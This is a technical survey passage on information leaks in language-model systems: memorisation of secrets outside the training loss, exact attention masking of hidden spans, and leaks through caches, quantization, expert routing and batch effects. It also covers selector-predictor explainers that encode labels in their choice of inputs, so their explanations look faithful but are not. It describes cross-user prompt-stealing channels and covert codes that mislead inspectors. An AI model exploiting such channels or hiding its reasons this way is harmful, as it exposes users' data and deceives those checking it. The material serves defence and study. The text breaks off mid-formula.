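Two designs make the answer depend only on x and D_U. One trains a separate model for each group, using only D_U, and the same approach works for departments or subject areas. The other trains one model on public data and, when a query arrives, retrieves passages from D_U and adds them to the prompt. The second design has to exclude forbidden passages before it picks the best ones. A system that picks the ten best passages from all of D and then drops the forbidden ones may return only seven, which reveals that three relevant secret passages exist.

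Separate models soon become impractical, because 20 users can form more than a million groups, and changing who may read a document requires retraining. Retrieval needs only one model and can apply such changes immediately. Wutschitz and colleagues tested it by having GPT-3 predict the abstracts of scientific articles, measuring perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. Given the first tenth of each abstract, GPT-3 scored 10.9 by itself, 10.6 after training on all the articles, and 9.71 when it could retrieve other articles by the same authors. On a sample of 50 abstracts, retrieval did about as well as separate models with access to the same documents (8.42 against 8.50).

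Differential privacy, a common alternative, adds noise during training to limit how much one person's data can change the model. A parameter, ε, sets the size of the permitted change. Differential privacy matches noninterference only when ε and a second parameter, δ, are both zero, which requires ignoring the private data altogether. Any larger value amounts to declassification. The protection also weakens when a secret appears in many people's documents, as the details of a shared project usually do.

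### Tokens left out of the training loss

Developers often fine-tune a language model on pairs of a prompt x and a target reply y. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss,

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reply. The prompt's tokens have no terms of their own, a practice called loss masking. It is easy to conclude that the model learns nothing from them. But x appears in every term, so it affects every update to the weights. The simplest case shows how. If a model predicts y as w × x and training reduces the squared error, each update to w is proportional to (y − wx) × x. Changing x changes the update, even though nobody trained the model to predict x.

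*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, measured the effect with canaries, which are invented training records containing known secrets. Each canary's target reply included a secret code. In one version the prompt also showed the code, and in another it showed "[redacted]" or a blanked-out patch of a screenshot. The target was the same in both, so the versions differed only in material outside the loss. After training, the researchers hid the code from the prompt and tested whether the model could supply it.

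They ranked the true code among all the candidates by the probability that the model gave it, and computed

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank).

With 10,000 four-digit codes, the top-ranked code scores 13.29 and one in the middle of the ranking scores 1, so a score near 1 suggests no memorisation.

| Model and task | Code visible in training prompt | Code redacted in training prompt |
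|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, sorting bank queries | median below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 (the maximum) by 16 appearances |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, operating a computer from screenshots | median 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 (the maximum) after 4 appearances |

The second task used longer codes and 20,000 candidates, which raises the maximum. The third task was rewriting emails. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, each reproduced all 64 secrets after 64 appearances when the code was redacted, and none when it was visible.

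If the models had ignored the tokens outside the loss, the two versions would have given the same results. When the prompt shows the code, the model can produce the target by copying, so training does little to link the code to the rest of the record. When the code is missing from the prompt, the model can reduce the loss only by storing that link in its weights. A developer who redacts secrets from prompts but overlooks them in the replies can therefore make memorisation much worse.

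Codes in a disguised form, such as binary, mostly had intermediate exposure. Exposure also depended on the other training records. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding canaries that appeared more often raised the median exposure of codes seen only once from 4.11 to 6.99. An audit result for one secret may therefore not hold for the same secret in a different training set.

All of these canaries had the secret in the target. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied personal details that appear only in the inputs. They trained models to write follow-up plans from German hospital reports, then gave them the text that preceded a patient's or doctor's name, plus the name's first letter. A Llama model with 1 billion weights completed the name correctly about 46 times on average across training runs, compared with 25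 times before fine-tuning. But the number of distinct names hardly changed, and an 8-billion-weight model completed names correctly less often after fine-tuning (48 times, down from 83). So the evidence that models leak names seen only in inputs is much weaker than the evidence that they leak secrets in targets. None of the four defences that Szep and colleagues tried eliminated the leakage.

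## Blocking part of the input inside a transformer

Deleting a passage before the model runs is simple and exact, but it gives everyone the same shortened document. Sometimes the passage has to stay because a lawyer needs to see a clause that the assistant must not use, or because one employee is allowed to ask about a paragraph that another is not allowed to read. Engineers can then leave the passage in the input and change the transformer's attention mask to keep it from affecting the rest of the computation. Some plausible changes to the mask still let information from the passage through.

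### The middle token

Suppose a prompt has three tokens: a hidden one, a middle one and a final one. The model predicts the next word from the final token. An engineer stops the final token from attending to the hidden token but does not change any other connection.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each position holds one number, and each layer replaces it with the average of the numbers that position may read. As in most language models, each position may read only itself and earlier positions. The hidden token's position starts at h and the others at 0.

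| | Hidden token | Middle token | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | h | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | h | h/2 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | h | 3h/4 | h/4 |

The block fails in the second layer, although it seems to work after the first, because the final token then reads the middle token, which has already read the hidden one. The final token's value ends at h/4, which reveals h exactly. If the engineer also stops the middle token from reading the hidden one, both tokens' values stay at 0. In general, the mask has to stop every token outside the hidden passage from reading any token inside it, in every layer.

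Masks designed for speed usually don't fully block the text they skip. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes models that write tags naming the parts of a long prompt to read next, while the serving software skips the other parts. The mask covers only the layers that can attend to the whole text, because the layers that read a short window of recent tokens or carry a running state already take little compute. The model also starts with everything visible, so a passage it keeps may already contain information from an earlier passage that it later drops. These gaps don't matter for speed, but they mean the skipped text can still influence the answer.

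### The softmax denominator

A mask can cover every connection and still leak if the software applies it at the wrong moment. Suppose the software computes the softmax weights first and then sets the hidden token's weight to zero. If a position reads one visible token with score 0 and one hidden token with score s, the visible token's weight is

e^0 / (e^0 + e^s) = 1 / (1 + e^s).

The visible token's weight is 0.5 when the hidden token's score s is 0 and about 0.047 when s is 3. Zeroing the hidden token's weight removes that token's value from the average, but its score remains in the denominator of the visible weight. If the visible token's value is 1, the position receives 0.5 in the first case and about 0.047 in the second. This is an explicit flow because the software computes the visible weight directly from the hidden score.

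Masking before the softmax removes the leak, because the hidden score then adds nothing to the denominator and the visible token's weight is 1 whatever the value of s. *Transformers meet Stochastic Block Models* (2022), in which a learned network chooses the masks, notes that computing the softmax over only the unmasked scores gives the same result.

Rescaling the remaining weights after zeroing also works in exact arithmetic, since 0.047/0.047 is 1, but it is less reliable in floating point. With several visible tokens, the hidden token's score can change how their weights round, and a very large score can make them all round to zero, so rescaling divides zero by zero.

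### The span noninterference proposition

Russinovich calls the exact version of this block a span veto, where a span is a marked run of tokens. At every layer, the mask also prevents tokens outside the span from attending to tokens inside it. Tokens inside the span can still attend to each other and to the text before them. This is safe for the same reason that a program can safely copy public data into a secret variable.

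The guarantee is a proposition with two conditions. Fix the span's position and its length in tokens, and suppose that:

- in every layer, nothing carries information from positions inside the span to positions outside it;
- the computation is deterministic and batch-invariant, meaning that the result for one input does not depend on which other inputs the hardware processes alongside it.

Then replacing the span's tokens with any others of the same number leaves every activation outside the span unchanged.

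The proof compares two prompts that differ only inside the span, and goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, each position's activation depends only on its own token, so the activations outside the span are the same in both prompts. If they agree after one layer, they also agree after the next. In that next layer, a position outside the span combines its own activation with whatever reaches it from other positions. By the first condition, nothing reaches it from inside the span, so it receives the same input in both prompts. The calculation also uses the tokens' positions and the shape of the mask, but these depend only on where the span lies. The activations outside the span therefore agree after every layer. The first condition alone guarantees this only in exact arithmetic, and the second makes the activations agree to the last bit.

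The argument extends to a whole reply. The model picks the first token from an activation outside the span, so it picks the same token for both prompts, provided that any random sampling uses the same random numbers. That token joins the visible text, and the same argument applies to the next token.

This proof, like the one Volpano and colleagues gave for their type system, lets the restricted part vary freely and shows that it cannot write to the permitted part. The result holds for any content of the span and any weights.

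### Testing the block

The first condition is a claim about software, and one forgotten layer would break it. Russinovich therefore runs four tests on each model, with the code that would serve real users:

- After a substitution inside the span, every activation outside it is identical to the last bit.
- The total attention weight from outside the span into it is exactly zero.
- For a document with no marked span, the modified and unmodified models give identical results.
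- The model cannot answer questions about eight facts that appear only inside a span. The unmodified model answers all eight.

The substitution test is the most useful because it can catch a leak through any channel, including ones the engineer did not think of, whereas the attention test checks only one. The eight questions are the weakest test because a 120-billion-parameter model that had only been trained to imitate the block also failed to answer any of them.

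The block passed all four tests on ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, from seven architecture families. A substitution test alone is weak evidence, but the proof already covers every possible input, so the tests only need to show that the software meets the proof's conditions.

Russinovich also compared the exact block with models trained to behave as if the span were absent. In each of 40 documents, Russinovich replaced the span with the same number of random tokens and added up the absolute changes in the model's scores for every possible next token. Under the exact block, the total was zero for all 40 documents. Training reduced the models' dependence on the span but did not remove it. The trained models' totals were above zero for every document, although 14 to 23 times smaller than those of the unmodified models. With gpt-oss-120B, for example, the median total was about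 310,000 for the unmodified model, 19,000 for the trained model and 0 under the block.

The model's answers alone would not have settled this. Under the exact block, which provably prevents leaks from the span, Gemma-3-4B still said yes 35% of the time when asked whether the document mentioned something that appeared only in the span. The unmodified model says yes about as often when asked the same questions about documents with no hidden span, so the answers reflected a general tendency to say yes. An auditor who counted them as leaks would have been wrong.

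The block also allows exact attribution. A user can block one passage, run the model again and compare the replies. If the computation is deterministic, any difference comes from the content of that passage.

### Length, position and surrounding text

The proposition compares only spans of equal length. If a form's diagnosis field takes one token for "none" and six for a particular disease, a model that cannot read the field can still distinguish them by the position of the text that follows. *Whisper Leak* (2025) lists earlier attacks on encrypted chatbot traffic that used length in similar ways. One reconstructed replies from the lengths of their tokens, and another linked the number of tokens in a reply to sensitive attributes.

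Russinovich recommends padding spans to fixed lengths. This stops length from being a channel only if every span gets the same length. If the software pads to the nearest of four lengths, the choice among them can still carry log2 4 = 2 bits.

Blocking a span's content also doesn't hide that the span exists. Even under the exact block, a simple classifier could locate the span almost perfectly from the model's activations. If a form has a marked criminal-record field only for people with a record, the field's presence reveals that they have one even when its content is blocked.

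The boundaries of the span must not depend on what it contains. If the closing marker is a fixed string, an attacker can write that string inside a hidden passage, which ends the span early and makes the rest of the passage visible. Random markers prevent this. Tokenizers also merge neighbouring characters, so the last hidden letter and the first visible one could end up in the same token. Russinovich's software keeps the markers outside the blocked region and checks that no merge crosses the boundary.

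Finally, the model can guess hidden content from the text around it. In a test on code review, Russinovich hid a planted vulnerability in each of 18 files. Reviewers under the exact block still reported vulnerabilities in 28% to 44% of the files, compared with 17% for harmless versions of the same code. When they saw a function with a missing body, they complained about the gap or speculated from the visible first line, and sometimes named the right kind of flaw. Noninterference held, because the reviewers relied on the visible code as a proxy for the hidden code.

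### Recurrent layers and stored keys

The proof needs every channel between positions to be closed, and attention is not always the only one. Many newer models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which are cheaper on long texts. A recurrent layer reads from left to right and carries a running state. In a simplified version,

state after token t = a × (state after token t − 1) + x_t,

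where a is a number between 0 and 1. If the state starts at 0 and the hidden token contributes h, the next token's state is a × h + x, which contains h. There is no attention weight to set to zero.

For these models, Russinovich computes the state a second time, as if the span had contributed nothing, and passes that version to positions outside the span. In the example, the next token then receives only x. Models do use the state to retrieve information from hidden spans. A Qwen model with recurrent layers, trained only to imitate the block, still retrieved 46% of the facts in such spans, although its attention to those spans was low.

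Caching can leak blocked input in a similar way. A server normally stores the keys and values of text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to reprocess a shared document for every question. Suppose it processes a document for a user who may read every paragraph. A second user, who may not read paragraph 3, then asks a question, and the server masks paragraph 3 for the tokens of that question. But the stored keys and values of paragraph 4 were computed when paragraph 4 could attend to paragraph 3. The question's tokens attend to paragraph 4 and get information about paragraph 3 through it, just as the final token did through the middle one. Keeping a separate cache for each group of users with the same permissions prevents this.

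Shared stores can also leak information through timing, because the server responds faster to text it has already processed. *Whisper Leak* mentions an attack that recovered other users' inputs this way. The proposition does not rule this out because it covers activations, not delays.

### Arithmetic that depends on other inputs

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces most unexplained variation in language models to this effect. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch. The hardware splits each long sum among several processors when the batch is small, to keep them all busy, but uses one processor per sum when the batch is large. The order of addition therefore depends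 on how many other people are using the server.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token. The model gave 80 different answers, although this method should produce only one. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

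Batch-invariant attention required a fixed size for the pieces into which the hardware divides a sum. A sum over 1,000 stored tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The usual method might make four pieces of 250 or some other number, depending on how busy the hardware is. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *IsoMoE* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 52% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, another serving program.

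This variation is usually noise, not a leak. If the number of other users doesn't depend on the hidden text, then changing the hidden text leaves the probability of each reply unchanged, and the probabilistic form of noninterference holds. But when a tester runs the substitution test and sees two different results, they can't tell whether the hidden text or a busier server caused the difference. This is the main reason for the second condition of the proposition.

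Other shortcuts do carry information. To save time, servers often round activations to 256 levels, with a step between levels of

(largest value − smallest value) / 255.

Some software computes one quantization step for everything it processes together. Suppose the smallest value is 0 and a visible token holds 0.4. If the largest value is 1, then 0.4 falls exactly on a level and is unchanged. If a hidden token raises the largest value to 100, the nearest level is about 0.392, so the visible token's value changes. This can happen even when the attention weights into the hidden text are exactly zero. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this effect can reveal one user's text to another in the same batch, and that at least four widely used frameworks allow the setting or use it by default. The same arithmetic would let a hidden span affect how the model processes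 the visible text in its own prompt. Computing a separate step for each token prevents this, and many serving programs already do so because it is also more accurate.

### Experts with limited room

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. In an ordinary transformer, each layer passes every token through the same network after attention. A mixture of experts has many such networks, called experts. A small router scores them for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run.

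Routing is a branch, because the model runs expert A only if expert A has the highest score. In the simplest design, the scores depend only on the token's own activation. For a token outside the span, that activation does not depend on the hidden text, so the choice of expert doesn't either, and the branch is harmless. The typing rule allows it because the condition and the result it controls are both permitted.

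Hardware works best when the experts have similar amounts to do, so many systems limit how many tokens each one accepts. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

K × C × (tokens in the batch) / (number of experts),

where K is the number of experts per token and C is a margin that the engineer chooses. A token that finds its expert full may skip it and keep its old activation.

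Take a hidden token followed by a visible one, and two experts with room for one token each. The visible token holds 1 and prefers expert A, which would add 1 to it. If the hidden token prefers expert B, the visible token gets its place in A and becomes 2. If the hidden token also prefers A, expert A is full and the visible token stays at 1. For the visible token v, the layer runs this program:

if A has room then v := v + A(v)

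The visible token's value reveals which expert the hidden token went to, even though the visible token never reads the hidden one. When expert A is full, no assignment runs, and the unchanged value carries the information, as in Fenton's example.

Systems often fill each expert's places in the order of the text, which only partly protects earlier tokens from later ones. If each token uses two experts, the usual method assigns every token's first choice before any token's second choice. A later token's first choice can therefore take the place that an earlier token needed for its second choice.

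In a mixture-of-experts model, tokens from different users may also compete for the same places. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) note in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that such a model is deterministic only for a whole batch, not for one text within it. Hayes and colleagues added a tight limit on how many tokens each expert in Mixtral accepts, then changed the other texts in a batch until the model's most likely answer to "1+1=" went from 2 to 1. They could not do this without the limit, which Mixtral does not have by default.

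### Selection that looks ahead

Another way to balance the work is expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the k tokens with the highest scores, so every expert gets exactly k. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to whole layers. The k highest-scoring tokens go through the layer, and the others skip it unchanged. A chosen token with activation x and score r becomes x + r × f(x), where f is the layer's computation.

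Let k = 1, and suppose the first token is visible and the second is hidden. The visible token has x = 1, r = 0.6 and f(x) = 1.

| Score of the hidden second token | Token chosen | Value of the visible first token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | first | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | second | 1 |

The first token now carries information about a token that comes after it. The standard mask doesn't prevent this, because it only stops tokens from attending to later ones, and this information flows through the comparison of scores. When experts pick tokens from a whole batch, information can also flow between users, and *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that this can reveal their text.

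A model writing a reply cannot select in this way because it has no later tokens to compare. In training, however, the whole text is present, and the model predicts the next token at each position. If the selection depends on the next token, the model can learn to infer that token from the selection.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, estimate how much the selection can carry. Suppose each of N experts chooses a share R = K/N of a text's T tokens. One expert can make that choice in as many ways as one can pick RT items from T, and the experts choose independently. Taking the logarithm of the total number of combinations and dividing by T gives more than

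K × log2((1 − R)/R)

bits per token in each layer. With 16 experts and an average of two per token, this is 2 × log2 7, or about 5.6 bits, and nine such layers give about 50 bits. Naming one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, so there is ample room to identify the next token. The formula is a low estimate of that room: a fuller count for long texts gives about 8.7 bits per layer. But this is the amount that the selection could carry, and a trained model may use much less.

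To test whether models use the channel, Wang and colleagues trained one with 2 billion parameters and varied the number of tokens from which each expert chose. Choosing from 512 neighbouring tokens at a time, which gives a single later token more influence, lowered the training loss by an abnormal 10% or so compared with larger groups. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens before grouping them, so that a token no longer competed with its own successors. This is good evidence that the model had learned to use information about later tokens through a code that nobody designed, like the one-pixel code for digits that Jethani and colleagues found.

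*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern. Sun and colleagues trained models with expert choice and then tested them without access to later tokens. When the experts had chosen from groups of 2,000 tokens, the loss rose from 2.874 in training to 2.910 in the test. With groups of 512,000, it rose only from 2.840 to 2.843. A leak would produce this pattern, since a model that relied on later tokens would do worse without them. Sun and colleagues instead propose that small groups give a noisy estimate of which tokens each expert should take. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations, whereas Wang and colleagues' shuffling does.

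### Routing each token by itself

These leaks all arise because tokens compete, so the fixes make each token's route independent of the others. The most direct fix is to remove the limit on each expert's capacity. Hayes and colleagues also tried shuffling the batch and giving experts more spare capacity. Both stopped their attack, but they only make interference less likely.

Removing the limit brings back the problem of uneven work. Wang and colleagues address it by adding a bias to each expert's score. After each training batch, they slightly lower the bias of overloaded experts and raise that of underused ones. The adjustment uses only earlier batches, so it gives a token no information about the rest of its own text. This spread the work far more evenly than the usual method, which adds a penalty for imbalance to the training loss. Predictions were also slightly better. In a model with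 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 9.50, compared with 9.56 for the usual method.

Sun and colleagues replace the comparison with a fixed threshold. During training, the software tracks the score that a token has typically needed for each expert to choose it. A token then goes to every expert for which its score exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 in the example above, the first token's score of 0.6 is enough, whatever the second token scores. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 2.620, practically the same as with expert choice from very large groups (2.621) and lower than when tokens chose their experts (2.687). However, the experiments also capped the number of tokens per expert to avoid running out of memory, and tokens would compete again whenever that cap took effect.

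Raposo and colleagues use the comparison only during training. They also train a small network to predict, from a token's own activation, whether the token would be among the top k. It soon reaches 99% accuracy, and the model uses its predictions instead of the comparison when generating text. Later tokens then no longer affect earlier ones, although they did during the training that set the model's weights.

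The soft mixture of experts that Puigcerver and colleagues built for images removes competition between tokens for experts, but it would make blocking a span harder. It gives each expert weighted averages of all the tokens in an input, so no token is left out and other inputs in the batch have no effect. The same averaging would carry hidden content to every position in the input. The weights come from a softmax over the tokens, so an engineer would also have to mask the hidden tokens there, before normalisation.

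Even when tokens choose their experts freely, rounding can make one token's output depend on another token. Russinovich found that the span block kept its bit-for-bit guarantee on gpt-oss-120B only if every expert processed every token, an arrangement called dense computation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) suggests a likely reason. An expert processes its tokens together as the rows of one matrix, so hidden tokens routed to the same expert as a visible one add rows. The extra rows can change the order of addition, just as a larger batch does. With dense computation, every expert always has the same number of rows, and the model multiplies the outputs it does not need by zero. In a model that normally runs two of 16 experts per token, this requires eight times as much expert computation.

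Such tiny differences matter because routing amplifies them. When two experts have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can decide which one runs. Gu and colleagues introduced differences of this size into a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 15.8% of its routing decisions changed. A more precise router reduced this only to 13.5%.

Gu and colleagues study software that runs some experts on a graphics processor and the rest on the main processor, which round differently. When they moved the experts of 12 layers from one to the other, only 5 of 56 answers to mathematics problems stayed the same. Some programs move experts while the model is running. If the moves depend on which experts are in demand, the experts selected for hidden tokens could affect the arithmetic applied to visible ones, even with batch-invariant routines. Gu and colleagues' program makes the graphics processor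 repeat the main processor's operations exactly, so the output is the same wherever an expert runs. It was also 1.26 times as fast, on average, as the fastest alternative they tested.

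## Selectors that signal through their choice of inputs

When engineers block a span, they decide what to hide before the model runs. In a selector-predictor system, the selector reads each input in full and then decides what to hide from the predictor. Its choice can depend on the text it hides, so the design does not fully prove which inputs mattered, although researchers often present it as a way to do so.

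### Training the two networks together

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) sets out the design for text. Its main test used beer reviews of about 145 words, with star ratings for look, smell and other qualities. The selector reads a review and gives each word a probability of selection. The software samples a selection from those probabilities, and the predictor estimates the rating from the selected words. For a beer rated five stars for look, the selected words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

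Nobody marks the right words in advance. Training adjusts both networks to lower the average of

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ1 × (words selected) + λ2 × (switches between selected and unselected words).

The developer sets the weights λ1 and λ2, which keep selections short and favour unbroken phrases. Training samples many selections, computes the loss for each, and makes those with low loss more likely. Meanwhile, the predictor learns to use whatever information the selections carry.

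This method often selects sensible words. In 994 reviews whose sentences people had labelled by topic, 96% of the words it selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a method based on attention weights. But the training loss depends only on the accuracy of the prediction and the layout of the selected words, so it is equally low whether the predictor predicts the rating from the words' meanings or from the selector's choice of them.

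### Certification of exclusion

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this design's supposed advantage "certification of exclusion", meaning that "any unselected input is guaranteed to have no contribution to prediction". *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) and Liu, Niu and colleagues' *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) repeat the claim almost word for word. Jain, Pinter and colleagues' *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) calls its version, FRESH, "faithful by construction" because the predictor receives only the selected text.

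If the selection stays fixed, unselected values cannot affect the answer, because they never reach the predictor. But, as in the film-review system, an unselected value can still change the answer by changing the selection. The certificate therefore covers only changes to unselected words that leave the selection unchanged.

The certificate can guarantee very little. The counting selector of Zheng and colleagues passes on one word for a positive review and two for a negative one. For a positive review, the certificate guarantees that rewriting everything after the first word won't change the answer, as long as the review stays positive. This is true but doesn't identify what made the review positive.

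The gap does not require such an artificial code. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gives a system that scores reviews by these rules:

| Phrase in the review | Word the selector shows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | −0.8 |
| "good" without either of these | "good" | 0.8 |
| none of these | nothing | 0 |

Changing "very good" to "very dull" lowers the score from 1 to 0. The score therefore depends on "good", but the explanation listed only "very".

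Camburu suggests checking the selection by giving the selected words to the whole system as if they were the complete input. Here, "very" alone scores 0 instead of 1, which reveals that a word is missing from the selection. This is in effect a substitution test that tries only one substitution, deleting everything unselected, so passing it proves little.

### One pixel for ten digits

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training can favour a code over an honest selection. Their first lemma makes three assumptions:

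- the input fully determines the label;
- there are at least as many input positions as possible labels;
- training penalises larger selections.

It also assumes that the system replaces unselected values with a special mask token, so the predictor can tell which positions were selected. Under these conditions, the best solution to the training objective selects at most one position per input.

The proof uses a code. For handwritten digits, the selector can recognise the digit itself and pick pixel 1 for a zero, pixel 2 for a one, and so on. The predictor only has to look up which pixel it received. Jethani and colleagues write the objective as a score to maximise, the average of

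log(probability given to the true label) − λ × (penalty for the size of the selection).

With the code, the predictor gives the true label a probability of 1, so the first term is 0, its highest possible value. If a system selects two or more pixels for some images, we can switch every image for which it selects anything to the code. This makes the predictions for those images perfect and gives each the smallest penalty that a non-empty selection can have. The score rises, so the original system was not the best solution.

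The penalty meant to keep explanations short gives a higher score to a selector that encodes the digit in its choice of pixel. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per selected pixel, and a selector that doesn't use such a code needs 40 pixels to identify a digit with certainty. It scores −0.4, while the selector that uses the code needs only one pixel and scores −0.01.

The one-pixel digit experiment came close to this solution. Chen and colleagues' method, L2X, got 96.0% of the digits right, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw whole images. Jethani and colleagues then tested how well the pixel's value alone predicts the digit. They gave the same pixels to a separate network trained on randomly selected pixels, so that the choice of pixel revealed nothing about the digit during training. This network got 11.4% right, barely better than guessing.

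They repeated this with two other jointly trained methods: INVASE, which other researchers had published, and BASE-X, which they built for comparison. They also tried chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart.

| Task | Method | Accuracy of the system | Accuracy that the selected values support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| Digits | INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Digits | BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
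| Chest X-rays | L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Chest X-rays | BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% |

BASE-X seems to have learned part of the code, since it marked some ones and sevens by selecting only a few pixels or none. On the X-rays, both systems were right about 75% of the time, although the content of the selected regions supported predictions little better than chance.

### How much a selection can carry

A selector that picks one pixel from a 28 × 28 image has 784 choices, so its choice can carry up to log2 784 = 9.6 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes only log2 10 = 3.3 bits. In general, a choice of k positions out of d can carry up to

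log2 C(d, k) bits,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from d. Two pixels can carry 18.2 bits.

How much a selector can signal through its choice of words depends heavily on the layout rules. If it can pick any 14 words from a 145-word beer review, the choice can carry about 63 bits. If the 14 words must form one unbroken phrase, the phrase can start in only 132 places, so the choice can carry only 7 bits. Lei and colleagues' penalty on switches between selected and unselected words therefore reduces the capacity considerably, but the selector can still signal a verdict of good or bad, which takes only 1 bit.

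These figures are upper limits. L2X hides pixels by multiplying them by zero, so if the image file stores black as zero, a selected black pixel looks the same as an unselected one. The selector can then signal only with pixels that contain some ink, and each image has far fewer than 784 of those, though evidently still enough.

A selector's choice of inputs can encode uncertainty as well as a label. In a further lemma, Jethani and colleagues drop the assumption that the input determines the label, and let each selection stand for a probability for every label. With at most one pixel selected out of 784, there are 785 possible selections, counting the empty one, which is enough to encode any of the ten digits at any of 78 levels of confidence. A predictor may therefore still be decoding selections even if its confidence varies sensibly from case to case.

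### Inputs that decide which inputs matter

The selector can also leave out an important input without using any arbitrary code. This happens with a branching input, meaning one that decides which other inputs matter.

Let a, b and c be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label y equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, y equals b with probability 0.9. The selector shows only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0, so it never shows c.

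Suppose it shows that a = 1. Someone who knows this value, but not why the selector chose it, has to allow for both values of c. Half the time y follows a, and half the time it follows b, which has nothing to do with a. The probability that y = 1 is therefore

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The predictor does better because it can infer c from which inputs were selected. It receives a value for a and a blank for b only when c = 1, so it can predict y = 1 with probability 0.9.

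Suppose a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. The selector shows a, and the system answers 1. If only c changes, to 0, the selector shows b, and the system answers 0. The explanation for the first answer was "a = 1", which leaves out c even though changing c reverses the answer.

A system that disclosed its use of c would show both c and the relevant bit. It would also be right 90% of the time, but it would incur the penalty for two inputs instead of one. Jethani and colleagues' second lemma generalises this comparison to labels that come from a decision tree. If every leaf of the tree uses a different set of inputs, the selector can show just the leaf's inputs, and the predictor can infer from the set which leaf applies. This scores better under the joint training objective than a system that also shows the inputs used only for branching.

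This works only if the leaves use different inputs. If y followed a when c = 1 and the opposite of a when c = 0, showing only a would not tell the predictor which rule applied. The lemma also compares only two systems, and in the three-bit case another system selects fewer inputs. Its selector works out the most likely label, then shows nothing if the label is 0 and any one input if it is 1. The predictor is still right 90% of the time, and the selector shows half an input on average. Hiding c therefore scores better on the training objective than showing it, but encoding the label directly scores better than both.

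Jethani and colleagues expect branching inputs to be common in practice. Their example is a system that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If a patient's blood level of troponin, which indicates heart damage, is abnormal, images of the heart best predict the risk. If the level is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector could therefore show the heart images for some patients and the X-ray for others, and never show the troponin level. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, the system would rely on the wrong kind of image, and a doctor who checked the explanation would have no reason to look at the blood test.

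Jethani and colleagues measured this on three artificial datasets with 11 inputs, in which the sign of the last input decides which of the others produce the label. The jointly trained methods selected the last input in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the method and dataset. The lemma implies that they would never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training and, for L2X, to a fixed selection size that left room to include the last input without a penalty. The methods' accuracy did not reveal the problem. On one dataset, INVASE was 80.6% accurate but selected the last input in 38% of cases. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent such leaks, selected it every time and was 79.6% accurate.

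### How a meaningless pattern becomes predictive

The lemmas describe the best possible solution, which real training might never reach. But training can still develop a complete code gradually from small accidents.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) described this problem early, calling it degeneration. A selector could show the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other, or highlight full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones. The paper includes a real example, a review that compares a beer to swamp water, which one system reduced to ". looks", "no" and "no". That system's selector also received a label predicted from the full text. The label was meant to help the selector find relevant words, but the selector could also encode it in its choice of words.

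The paper's remedy is a third network that predicts the label from the words the selector leaves out. Training penalises the selector if this network does well, so the selector has to include the words that matter. Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can include them all and still add its one-word or two-word signal. The predictor can then ignore the relevant words and use only the signal, while their presence would make the selection look more reasonable.

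Liu and colleagues explain how a code can start in a dataset that has no misleading patterns of its own. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a full stop. A full stop then says nothing about the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pick a full stop from 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. In symbols, with g for the selector,

P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = 0.5
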